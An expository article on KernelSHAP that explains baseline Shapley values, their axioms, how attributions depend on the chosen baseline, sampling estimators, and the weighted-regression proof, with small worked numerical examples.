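# KernelSHAP and the Averaging of Shapley Values over Many Baselines

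## Explaining one prediction with Shapley values and a baseline

KernelSHAP explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of input features and returns a number, such as a credit score or an estimated house price, and KernelSHAP gives each feature a signed share of that number. The shares are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. KernelSHAP needs only the model's outputs, so it works equally well on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a formula written by hand. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the method in 2017.

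Dividing a prediction among the input features requires a point of comparison. If a model scores a loan applicant at 620, for example, we can't say how much of that score comes from income until we choose another income to compare it with. Users usually choose a second input, called the baseline, and divide the difference between the model's two outputs among the features. Because the explanation depends on the baseline, many users average the explanations from a large number of baselines, in the extreme case from every point in the training data.

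### From a model to a game

Let f be the model and d the number of features. The target t is the input whose prediction we want to explain, and the baseline b is the input we compare it with. The task is to find numbers φ₁ to φ_d, one per feature, that add up to f(t) − f(b). According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), most methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature shares are designed to divide this difference.

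For a linear model, each feature's share is simply its coefficient times the difference between its target and baseline values. Most models in use are not linear, and in these models the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others. If we move from b to t one feature at a time, the credit each feature gets therefore depends on the order of the changes.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the Shapley value with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. If the owner knows the profit for every possible group of employees, the Shapley value gives the share of the total to credit to each employee. As they point out, a model is not yet a game of this kind. A game assigns a number to any set of players, whereas a model needs a value for every feature. So before anyone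 can compute a Shapley value, they have to decide what it means for a feature to be absent.

The simplest decision is that an absent feature takes its value from the baseline. A coalition S is a subset of the features that keep the target's values. The hybrid point for S has the target's values on S and the baseline's values everywhere else, even where the mixture describes nobody who could exist. The value function is the model's output there:

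v(S) = f(target's values on S, baseline's values elsewhere)

The hybrid point is the baseline when the coalition is empty, so v(∅) = f(b), and the target when the coalition contains every feature, so v equals f(t). Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the Shapley value of this game baseline Shapley. Some authors call a hybrid point a "composite input" and others call it a "synthetic" one, and the target is often called the "explicand".

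### The Shapley value of a feature

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The players join one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. A player's marginal contribution is the change in the group's worth when that player joins, and the Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all orders.

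In one of Shapley's examples, a landlord owns a cornfield and peasants own only their labour. Neither the landlord alone nor the peasants alone can grow anything. With one landlord and one peasant, whoever joins second adds the whole crop. Each joins second in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the crop.

Going through orders is wasteful, because many of them place the same group ahead of a given player. Grouping those together gives the usual formula. For feature i,

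φᵢ = Σ [ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i, and s is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order: there are s! ways to arrange the features ahead of i and (d − s − 1)! ways to arrange those behind it, out of d! orders in all. With three features the weights are ⅓ for the empty coalition, ⅙ for each of the two coalitions of one, and ⅓ for the coalition of two. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write this case out term by term, and it is small enough to do by hand.

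Take the model f(x) = x₁x₂ + 2x₃, the target t = (2, 3, 1) and the baseline b = (0, 0, 0). The model gives 8 at the target and 0 at the baseline, so there are 8 units to divide. Three features make eight coalitions:

| Coalition | Hybrid point | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| {1} | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| {2} | (0, 3, 0) | 0 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| {1, 2} | (2, 3, 0) | 6 |
| {1, 3} | (2, 0, 1) | 2 |
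| {2, 3} | (0, 3, 1) | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (2, 3, 1) | 8 |

Feature 1 can join nothing, {2}, {3} or {2, 3}. Taking those in turn,

φ₁ = ⅓(0 − 0) + ⅙(6 − 0) + ⅙(2 − 2) + ⅓(8 − 2) = 3

The sum for feature 2 has the same four terms, so φ₂ = 3. Feature 3 adds 2 to every coalition it joins, so φ₃ = 2. The Shapley values are (3, 3, 2), and they add up to 8.

Features 1 and 2 are like the landlord and the peasant. The product is zero while either feature is zero, so whichever is added second contributes the full 6.

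### What the four axioms require

Averaging over random orders is one reasonable way to share credit, and a reader might wonder why it should be preferred to others. The standard defence is a theorem. Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms, which most authors now give as four. As conditions on an explanation they come to this:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to f(t) − f(b). No part of the gap goes unexplained, and the explanation does not account for more than the gap.
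- Symmetry: if two features have the same effect on every coalition that contains neither of them, they get equal shares. Features 1 and 2 above qualify, even though their target values, 2 and 3, are different.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output, whichever coalition it joins, gets zero. A feature that the model ignores therefore gets no credit and no blame.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two models, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two. Together with rescaling, this means that a feature's share in a forest that averages its trees is the average of its shares in the separate trees.

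The example shows why only one rule satisfies these four conditions. The model is the sum of x₁x₂ and 2x₃. With the zero baseline, the first part has value 6 for any coalition that contains both feature 1 and feature 2, and 0 for any other. Feature 3 is a dummy there and gets 0. Features 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so symmetry makes their shares equal, and efficiency makes the total 6, so each gets 3. In the second part only feature 3 matters, so it gets 2. By additivity, the shares for the whole model are (3, 3, 2), found without averaging over orders. The general proof, which Sarpong and Commey summarise, works the same way. It first subtracts f(b) from every value so that v(∅) is zero, which doesn't affect the shares because the formula uses only differences between values of v. Any game can then be written in exactly one way as a sum of simple games, each with a fixed value for coalitions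 that contain a certain group and 0 for all others. The axioms determine the shares in each simple game, and therefore in the sum.

The theorem applies only after someone has chosen a value function. Sundararajan and Najmi also point out that if the axioms are restated as conditions on the model f, and the features can vary continuously, infinitely many methods satisfy all four. One is integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the model along the straight line from baseline to target. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³, with target (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the total to divide is 216. Baseline Shapley gives 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, while integrated gradients gives them 180 and 36.

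Sundararajan and Najmi need two more conditions, plus some technical ones, to single out baseline Shapley. Affine scale invariance means that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the shares as long as it applies to the target, the baseline and the model together. Demand monotonicity means that if the output never falls when a feature rises, a higher target value for that feature never reduces its share. Both seem sensible, but a user who cites "the unique fair explanation" is relying on them as well as on Shapley's four conditions, and all of these conditions take the baseline as fixed.

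### The same prediction with two other baselines

The table gives the eight outputs again for the same model and target, first with the baseline b = (1, 1, 0) and then with b = (4, 2, 3).

| Coalition | Hybrid point, b = (1, 1, 0) | Output | Hybrid point, b = (4, 2, 3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | (4, 2, 3) | 14 |
| {1} | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | (2, 2, 3) | 10 |
| {2} | (1, 3, 0) | 3 | (4, 3, 3) | 18 |
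| {3} | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (4, 2, 1) | 10 |
| {1, 2} | (2, 3, 0) | 6 | (2, 3, 3) | 12 |
| {1, 3} | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | (2, 2, 1) | 6 |
| {2, 3} | (1, 3, 1) | 5 | (4, 3, 1) | 14 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (2, 3, 1) | 8 | (2, 3, 1) | 8 |

The same weights as before give these Shapley values:

| Baseline | f(t) − f(b) | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| (4, 2, 3) | −6 | −5 | 3 | −4 |

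Feature 1 ties for the largest share against the first baseline. Against the last baseline, its share is the largest in absolute size but has the opposite sign. Feature 3's share changes from 2 to −4.

A little algebra shows where the changes come from. In half of the orders feature 1 switches to its target value while feature 2 is still at its baseline value, and the output moves by (t₁ − b₁)b₂. In the other half feature 2 has already switched, and the output moves by (t₁ − b₁)t₂. The average is

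φ₁ = (t₁ − b₁)(t₂ + b₂) / 2

and φ₂ is the same with the subscripts exchanged. Since all the values of feature 2 here are positive or zero, the sign of φ₁ depends on whether the target lies above or below the baseline on feature 1. The target's 2 is above 0 and 1, and below 4. The formula also shows that the steady 3 for feature 2 is a coincidence. It is a change of 3 multiplied by an average of 1 in the first case, 2 multiplied by 1.5 in the second, and 1 multiplied by 3 in the third.

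All three explanations are correct. Sarpong and Commey make the point with an even smaller model, x₁x₂, at the target (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), feature 1 gets 0 because it has the same value in both inputs, and feature 2 gets 1. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) describe every such explanation as contrastive: it explains why the model gave this output rather than the one it gave for some other input. For example, if software grades a student's work B+, they consider it more useful to compare that work with work that earned an A−, the next grade up, than with all submissions. They also warn that a feature's share can be positive against one reference and negative against another, as happens to features 1 and 3 here.

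This dependence is helpful when the user has a definite question. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. If the baseline matches the applicant on age and everything else the applicant cannot change, those features get a share of exactly zero. The whole gap is then attributed to features the applicant can change.

Often users have no definite question and look for a neutral baseline instead. All zeros is a common choice, but Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary it can be. They use a linear model of height, weight and gender to explain a prediction for a man. Gender gets a share of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 and the model is adjusted to give the same predictions. The share changes because the zero baseline represents a man under the first coding and a woman under the second. (This does not violate affine scale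 invariance, which requires recoding the baseline too.) Using the mean of each feature as the baseline removes this problem for a linear model, but the baseline person is then half male and half female, unlike anyone in the data.

More recent work has not solved this problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference point, and that switching between zero, mean and median can change the attributions fundamentally. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which deals with neural networks trained on physics problems, recommends choosing the baseline case by case. Zero is not an admissible value for some physical quantities, such as permeability and density. For one sample of a problem about flow through a porous material, two baselines gave severely different attributions, while the paper's scores for faithfulness to the model hardly depended on the baseline.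 A good faithfulness score may therefore be little help in choosing a baseline. Averaging over many baselines means the user doesn't have to choose a single one, but someone still has to decide which ones to include.

### The number of model outputs

The worked example needed eight outputs for each baseline, and the same eight served all three features. With d features there are 2ᵈ coalitions, each with its own hybrid point, so ten features need 1,024 outputs, twenty need about a million and thirty about a billion. At a millisecond per output, twenty features take around 17 minutes and thirty take twelve days, for one target and one baseline. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact work at about 20 features. Only features on which the target and the baseline differ count towards d, since switching the others changes nothing.

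The figure of 2ᵈ applies when the model is a black box, and knowing the model's structure may reduce the computation greatly. For a linear model, the coefficients are enough. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that baseline Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for single decision trees and for tree ensembles that predict a quantity. It also proves that, for neural networks and for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote, the problem is intractable in the worst case (NP-hard or similarly hard), even with a single baseline. KernelSHAP assumes nothing about the inside of the model, so it must either compute all 2ᵈ outputs or estimate the shares from a sample of coalitions.

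## 1988 to 2016: a least-squares form of the Shapley value, and averaging over random inputs

KernelSHAP combines two ideas that researchers had worked out separately. Game theorists had known since 1988 that the Shapley value is the solution of a weighted regression. From 2010 on, researchers explaining classifiers filled in absent features with random values and averaged the results, so that they didn't have to choose a single baseline.

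### The Shapley value as a best fit

It takes 2ᵈ numbers to describe a game, but an additive game needs only d, because each player has a fixed worth and a coalition is worth the sum of its members. We can therefore summarise a complicated game by the additive game that fits it best. With v(∅) again subtracted from every value, we look for the numbers x₁ to x_d that minimise

Σ w(s) × [ v(S) − Σ xᵢ ]²

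The outer sum runs over all coalitions S except the empty and the full one, and the inner sum runs over the members of S. The weight w(s) depends only on s, the number of members of S. The numbers x₁ to x_d must add up to the value of the full coalition, as the efficiency axiom requires.

Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, report that Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau solved this problem in 1988 for all positive weights of this kind. One choice of weights makes the solution the Shapley value:

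w(s) = 1 / C(d − 2, s − 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. (Faigle and Grabisch print C itself rather than its reciprocal, which can give a different answer when there are four or more players.) With ten features, a coalition of one or of nine has weight 1, and a coalition of five has weight 1/70. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant changes nothing, and a rescaled version of them is now known as the Shapley kernel.

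With three features the weights are all 1, so the result is easy to check on the model x₁x₂ + 2x₃ with the zero baseline. The Shapley values (3, 3, 2) fit {3} and {1, 2} exactly and miss each of the other four coalitions by 3, for a total squared error of 36. The alternatives (4, 4, 0) and (2, 2, 4) also add up to 8, but each has a total squared error of 48.

Faigle and Grabisch prove that every rule for sharing credit that is linear in the game solves some least-squares problem, so being a best fit does not by itself distinguish the Shapley value. With equal weights and no efficiency condition, for example, the solution is the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions with every coalition counted equally. The argument for the Shapley value still rests on its axioms, and the regression is another way to compute it. An exact fit saves no work because it needs the value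 of every coalition, as Covert and Lee (2021) point out in *Improving KernelSHAP*, but the regression can also be fitted to a sample of coalitions.

### Filling in absent features with random values

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) tried to correct a fault in earlier explanation methods, which varied one feature at a time and measured the change in the average prediction. Suppose the model computes x₁ OR x₂ and the input being explained is (1, 1). Changing either value alone leaves the output at 1, so these methods give both features a score of zero, although together the features determine the output.

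The remedy is to consider every coalition, which again raises the question of what it means for a feature to be absent. In 2009 Štrumbelj and Kononenko had retrained the classifier for each coalition, using only the features in it. That requires the training data and the learning algorithm, and the explanation is then no longer about a single fixed model. In 2010 they kept the original model and averaged over the values that the absent features could take:

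v(S) = average over all y of [ f(target's values on S, y's values elsewhere) − f(y) ]

Here y runs through every combination of feature values with equal weight. In the OR example, the average output over the four possible inputs is ¾. Fixing one or both features at the target's values makes the output always 1, so v is 0 for the empty coalition and 1 − ¾ = ¼ for the other three. Each feature therefore gets ⅛.

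Each y serves as a baseline, and the shares now add up to the difference between f(t) and the average prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko chose equal weights to avoid assuming that some feature values matter more than others. As a result, a combination that has never been observed counts as much as a common one.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, treated classifiers and regression models together and began from a different definition. There v(S) is the expected prediction given that the features in S have the target's values, less the expected prediction when nothing is known. This is the conditional approach: absent features follow their distribution given the features present. That distribution is hard to work with, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko assumed that the features are independent. The features present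 then carry no information about the absent ones, and the formula becomes

v(S) = Σ p(w) × [ f(target's values on S, w's values elsewhere) − f(w) ]

where p(w) is the probability of the input w. Filling in absent features without regard to those present is the marginal approach. We can still use the formula when features are correlated, but it no longer gives the conditional expectation.

It also leaves open what p should be. Merrick and Taly found it somewhat unclear whether the method is meant to use a uniform distribution or the distribution of the data.

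### Drawing an order and an input together

The Shapley value of this game is an average over all orders of the features and, within each order, over all inputs w. Other researchers had already estimated Shapley values from a random sample of orders, but here every sampled order would still need the average over inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko sampled both at once. To estimate the share of feature i, their algorithm works as follows:

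1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Draw a random input w.
3. Build two hybrid points. In both, the features ahead of i in the order have the target's values and the features behind it have w's values. Feature i itself has the target's value in one and w's value in the other.
4. Run the model on both points and record the difference.
5. Go back to step 1 for a fresh order and a fresh input. After m rounds, average the differences.

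Take x₁x₂ + 2x₃ again with the target (2, 3, 1), and draw w with equal probability from the three earlier baselines, (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 3). We want the share of feature 1. Suppose we draw the order 2, 1, 3 and the input (4, 2, 3) in the first round. The hybrid points are (2, 3, 3) and (4, 3, 3), and the difference in output is 12 − 18 = −6. If we draw the order 3, 1, 2 and the input (1, 1, 0) in the second round, the points are (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and the difference is 4 − 3 = 1. The estimate after two rounds is −2.5. The exact share is 0, the average of feature 1's shares for the three baselines, 3, 2 and −5.

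Two rounds are too few, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning it doesn't tend to come out too high or too low. Its variance after m rounds is σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single difference. In this example σ² is about 16.3, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes around 1,600 rounds. Enumerating the 24 outputs would take far less computation here.

The comparison changes with more data, because σ²/m does not depend on the number of inputs that w could come from. If we replaced the three inputs with a million that gave the same spread of differences, 1,600 rounds would still be enough. Similarly, the sample an opinion poll needs for a given accuracy hardly depends on the size of the country.

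For a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1, so σ² is at most 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that even in this worst case, about 65,000 rounds per feature put 99% of the estimated shares within 0.01 of their true values. For 20 features, that takes 2.6 million model outputs. Evaluating every coalition against each of 10,000 baselines takes about 10 billion outputs, and this number grows in proportion to the number of baselines.

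Their measurements on real data also show that the size of the data set matters little. Nursery has 12,960 rows and Monks2 has only 432, but the hardest model to explain on Monks2 would need almost seven times as many samples as the hardest on Nursery, because the Monks2 model's differences vary more.

The running time grows with the number of features, since each feature needs its own rounds. On a data set with 279 features, explaining one prediction of a boosted classifier took more than an hour on a 2010 laptop. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Because the algorithm estimates each share separately, the estimates may not add up exactly to the difference being divided.

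The 2014 version reduces computation by giving more rounds to features whose differences vary more. It runs a few rounds for every feature, then gives each further round to the feature where it is expected to reduce the error most. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's tests, this helped considerably more than replacing the random draws with an evenly spread sequence.

They also tested whether the explanations help people. In the test, 122 computer science students studied a model's predictions for seven inputs and then tried to predict its output for four more, first without the feature shares and then with them. One task was to work out how fast crickets chirp. The students made smaller errors with the shares, and so did the 66 who got a different task the second time. But the shares always came in the second round, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

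In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) credit the 2010 paper with first proposing Shapley values for explaining predictions, and they list shap, captum and shapiq among the software packages that still include the sampling algorithm. Work since 2022 has used this kind of joint sampling to reduce the computation needed to average over many baselines.

### Replacing features with values from real data

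In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick developed a similar method for finding out which inputs a decision system uses. Their example is a moving company whose hiring software receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. An analyst can replace each woman's recorded gender with a random value. If the software still accepts the same share of women, it is not relying on gender, even if gender correlates strongly with its decisions.

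Replacing one feature at a time often reveals nothing, as in the OR example. Datta and colleagues examined a classifier's decisions about 19,537 people in US census data, and for more than half of them no feature had any influence by itself. They therefore replaced whole sets of features, drawing the new values for a set together from their joint distribution in the data. For one person, the estimate uses every row of the data set. In terms of hybrid points,

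v(S) = (1/n) Σ f(target's values on S, b's values elsewhere)

where the sum runs over all n rows b. The rows serve as the background data, the set of baselines behind an averaged explanation. Datta and colleagues count the features replaced rather than the features kept, but this doesn't affect the Shapley values. Reversing an order turns every removal into an addition, and all orders are equally likely.

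One of their cases is a 23-year-old man whom a classifier put in the low-income group despite capital gains of more than $14,000. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so he might have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin was the reason. The Shapley values instead pointed mainly to his marital status, his family relationship and his education.

Datta and colleagues' formula for sets draws the replaced features jointly, which preserves the correlations among them. Merrick and Taly instead read the method as drawing each absent feature separately from its own distribution. Their version of the hiring example shows how much such choices matter. The model hires only men who can lift. Among the applicants, 50% are men who can lift, 40% men who cannot, and 10% women who cannot. The applicant being explained is a man who can lift, so the model outputs 1.

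| Source of the absent values | Average output | Share of "male" | Share of "can lift" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Whole rows of the data | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |

The model treats its two inputs symmetrically, so they get equal shares under the uniform distribution. When the comparisons are drawn from the data, where 90% of applicants are men, being male rarely distinguishes the target from the person he is compared with, so it gets a small share. Neither result is a mistake, but a reader would be wrong to infer from the small share that the model hardly uses gender.

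Datta and colleagues also bound the number of sampled rows needed, independently of the size of the data set. They used 37,000 samples to keep the error below 0.01 with a probability of at least 95%. The census data had only about 31,000 rows, so using every row would have taken less computation for any one coalition, and sampling this many rows saves work only on larger data sets. With these samples, computing one person's Shapley values took seven to nine seconds for three of the four types of model they tested, and 42 minutes for the fourth, a support vector machine that was slow to evaluate.

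Their framework also allows a single baseline. To ask why person A got a different decision from person B, the analyst replaces A's features with B's.

### LIME's regression with hand-chosen weights

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model, usually a linear one, to the complicated model's behaviour near the target. LIME represents the target as a list of components that can be switched on or off, such as the words in a text, and runs the complicated model on copies of the target with random selections of components switched off. It then fits a linear model to the outputs by weighted regression, giving more weight to inputs closer to the target, and uses the coefficients as the explanation.

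LIME's problem is close to the 1988 one, since both fit an additive function to the values of coalitions. But in LIME the user chooses the weights. These typically shrink as more components are switched off, whereas the weights that give the Shapley value are as large for a coalition of one feature as for a coalition that lacks only one. LIME's coefficients are therefore not Shapley values in general, and the explanation depends on the weights chosen.

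Late in 2016, Lundberg and Lee took up both approaches. Their paper *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* extends Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method into a common framework for a wide range of explanation methods, including LIME.

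## 2017: KernelSHAP turns the calculation into a weighted regression

LIME leaves the weights in its regression to the user. In *A unified approach to interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) worked out which weights make the regression return Shapley values. They called the method Kernel SHAP, where SHAP stands for "Shapley additive explanations". The weights had already appeared in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, where Lundberg and Lee still called the shares "expectation Shapley values".

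The 2017 paper begins with a form that many explanations have in common:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is the feature's share. Lundberg and Lee found this form in LIME, in three earlier uses of the Shapley value, and in two methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. To choose among explanations of this form, they set three conditions. The shares and φ₀ must add up to the model's output at the target. A feature that the target lacks must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, its share must not fall. They concluded that only the Shapley values meet all three conditions.

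This conclusion holds only if we add a fourth condition, symmetry, which gives equal shares to features that have the same effect on every coalition. Lundberg and Lee relied on a theorem that Peyton Young proved in 1985, which requires symmetry, but they believed that the condition was redundant here. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample, and *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* makes the same objection. Suppose the features always join in the order 1, 2, 3, and each is credited with what it adds. In the running example, with the model x₁x₂ + 2x₃, the target (2, 3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0), the shares are (0, 6, 2). They add up to 8, and a feature's share never falls when its contributions rise. But features 1 and 2 get different shares even though they have the same effect on every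 coalition.

### The regression step by step

For one target and one baseline, the full calculation has four steps:

1. Write each coalition as a list z of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature that keeps the target's value. With three features, {1, 3} becomes (1, 0, 1).
2. Build the hybrid point for each coalition and run the model on it. The output is v(S).
3. Give each coalition of s features the weight k(s) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]. This is the Shapley kernel.
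4. Find the numbers φ₀ to φ_d that minimise Σ k(s) × [v(S) − g(z)]², where the sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. Two constraints apply: φ₀ = v(∅), and φ₁ to φ_d add up to v(all) − v(∅).

The coefficients φ₁ to φ_d are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee give the computation time as on the order of 2ᵈ + d³, where the first term comes from the coalitions and the second from solving the equations. With 20 features, the first term is about a million and the second is only 8,000, so the coalitions account for nearly all the time.

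The weight looks less forbidding once the factorials cancel:

k(s) = 1 / [d × C(d − 2, s − 1)]

This is the 1988 weight divided by d, so the two regressions have the same solution. With three features, every weight is 1/3. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for a coalition of one or three features and 1/8 for a coalition of two.

The two constraints come from the same formula. When s = 0 or s = d, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so any error on the empty or full coalition would make the weighted sum infinite. The best fit must therefore match both exactly. On the empty coalition every zᵢ is 0, so g equals φ₀, and φ₀ must equal v(∅). On the full coalition every zᵢ is 1, so φ₀ and the shares must sum to v(all).

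Lundberg and Lee advise using these two equations to eliminate two of the unknowns, which removes the infinite weights. A cruder way is to replace infinity with a large finite weight. A short demonstration program in the documentation of SHAP, the software package for these methods, uses 10,000. In the running example, this weight gives the correct shares and an intercept of −0.0002 instead of 0.

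The regression works the same way whether v is the model's output at one hybrid point or an average over many baselines. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional approach but then, like Štrumbelj and Kononenko, assume independent features, which makes the conditional approach equivalent to the marginal one. If the model is also linear, a single baseline made of the feature means is enough.

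### Why the coefficients are the Shapley values

The proof compares two features at a time. Moving a little credit from feature j to feature i leaves the total the same, so both constraints still hold. The fitted value also stays the same for every coalition that contains both features or neither. It changes only for coalitions with exactly one of the two, and these come in pairs, T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T is any set of the other features.

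At the best fit, no small transfer of this kind can reduce the error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ k(t + 1) × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) − (φᵢ − φⱼ) ] = 0

where the sum runs over all T and t is the number of features in T. So φᵢ − φⱼ is a weighted average of how much more each T is worth with i than with j. There are C(d − 2, t) sets of size t, and each has the weight 1 / [d × C(d − 2, t)], so the sets of each size have a total weight of 1/d. The Shapley kernel thus gives every size the same influence on the comparison of two features. After we divide by the sum of all the weights, (d − 1)/d, a single set T counts for

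1 / [(d − 1) × C(d − 2, t)] = t! (d − t − 2)! / (d − 1)!

Now we do the same with the Shapley formula. The value v(T ∪ {i}) enters φᵢ when i joins T, with weight t! (d − t − 1)! / d!. It enters φⱼ with a minus sign when j joins T ∪ {i}, with weight (t + 1)! (d − t − 2)! / d!. In φᵢ − φⱼ the two weights add up to t! (d − t − 2)! / (d − 1)!, which is the weight in the regression. The value v(T ∪ {j}) gets the same weight with a minus sign, and the values of coalitions with both features or neither cancel.

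The regression coefficients and the Shapley values therefore have the same differences between features. They also have the same total, because the constraint on the regression matches the efficiency axiom. Two lists with the same total and the same differences are identical, so the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. The argument also explains where the kernel comes from. Herren and colleagues call the regression weights a transformation of the original Shapley weights, and each regression weight is the sum of two neighbouring Shapley weights, rescaled.

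### The running example, with three features and with four

The six coalitions that enter the regression all have the weight 1/3:

| Coalition | z | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 6 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |

To compare features 1 and 2, we let T be the empty set and then {3}. The differences are 0 − 0 = 0 and 2 − 2 = 0, so φ₁ = φ₂. To compare features 1 and 3, we let T be the empty set and then {2}. The differences are 0 − 2 = −2 and 6 − 2 = 4, and their average is 1, so φ₁ is one more than φ₃. The shares must add up to 8, so they are (3, 3, 2).

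A computer solves the same problem with matrices. Covert and Lee give a closed-form solution using weights that add up to 1, so each of the six coalitions now has weight 1/6. Let A be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the total weight of the coalitions that contain both i and j. It has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 everywhere else. Let c be the list whose i-th entry is the weighted sum of v(S) over the coalitions that contain i. Here c = (4/3, 4/3, 1).

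Without the constraint on the total, the best fit is A⁻¹c = (1.8, 1.8, 0.8). These numbers add up to 4.4, which is 3.6 short of 8. The closed-form solution corrects the total while worsening the fit as little as possible. Since swapping any two features leaves A unchanged, this means adding 1.2 to each number, and the result is again (3, 3, 2).

With three features, the Shapley kernel gives all six coalitions the same weight. With four features its weights differ, and making them equal can change the shares. Let the model be x₁x₂x₄ + 2x₃, with the target (2, 3, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros. The product adds 6 once features 1, 2 and 4 are all present, and feature 3 always adds 2. Comparing features 3 and 1 takes four sets T:

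| T | v(T ∪ {3}) − v(T ∪ {1}) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1/4 |
| {2} | 2 | 1/8 |
| {4} | 2 | 1/8 |
| {2, 4} | −4 | 1/4 |

The weighted average is 0, so features 1 and 3 get equal shares. By symmetry, features 2 and 4 get the same as feature 1, and the solution is (2, 2, 2, 2). If all the weights were equal, the average would be 0.5 and the solution would be (1.875, 1.875, 2.375, 1.875). Feature 3 would then get 2.375, although it adds exactly 2 to every coalition it joins.

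### How the proof reached its present form

In the May 2017 version, Lundberg and Lee reported a proof for up to ten features and, for more than ten, a check on thousands of random models. A reviewer for NIPS (2017) called the proof in the supplement incomplete and hastily written. The regression and the Shapley formula both multiply the list of all v(S) by fixed coefficients to get the shares, so the reviewer expected a comparison of those coefficients. The supplement's program compared only the final shares for one specific model. The reviewer still recommended acceptance and later noted that Lundberg and Lee had addressed these concerns.

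Van Batenburg compares the coefficients for any number of features by using the constraint on the total to eliminate one share, solving the remaining regression with matrix algebra, and checking case by case that each v(S) has the same multiplier as in the Shapley formula.

Van Batenburg also found a gap in a general proof by Lundberg and Lee. The proof gives the empty and the full coalition a finite weight, solves the regression, and lets the weight grow without limit. It assumes that the solutions then approach the solution of the constrained problem, which isn't true of every minimisation problem. The pairwise argument closes the gap here. The empty and the full coalition never contain exactly one of two features, so their weight doesn't affect the differences between shares. Only the intercept and the total can be wrong, and their errors shrink to zero as the weight grows.

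### What "kernel" means here

The name has caused some confusion. The statisticians Masayoshi Mase, Art Owen and Benjamin Seiler, for example, describe KernelSHAP as replacing the model f with a kernel regression. Kernel regression estimates an unknown function at a point by averaging the outcomes observed nearby, with weights that shrink with distance according to a function called the kernel. If KernelSHAP worked this way, it would explain a smoothed copy of the model, and errors in the copy would carry over into the explanation.

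KernelSHAP runs f itself on every hybrid point and makes no such copy. The function it fits is linear in the zeros and ones of the coalition vector, as *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) explains in a comparison of several explanation methods. This function approximates v, not f. In the running example, it is 3z₁ + 3z₂ + 2z₃, which has a value for each of the eight coalitions but not for an input such as x₁ = 1.5.

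The word "kernel" comes from LIME, whose weights shrink with distance from the target. Lundberg and Lee kept the word when they replaced the weights, although the Shapley kernel doesn't measure closeness.

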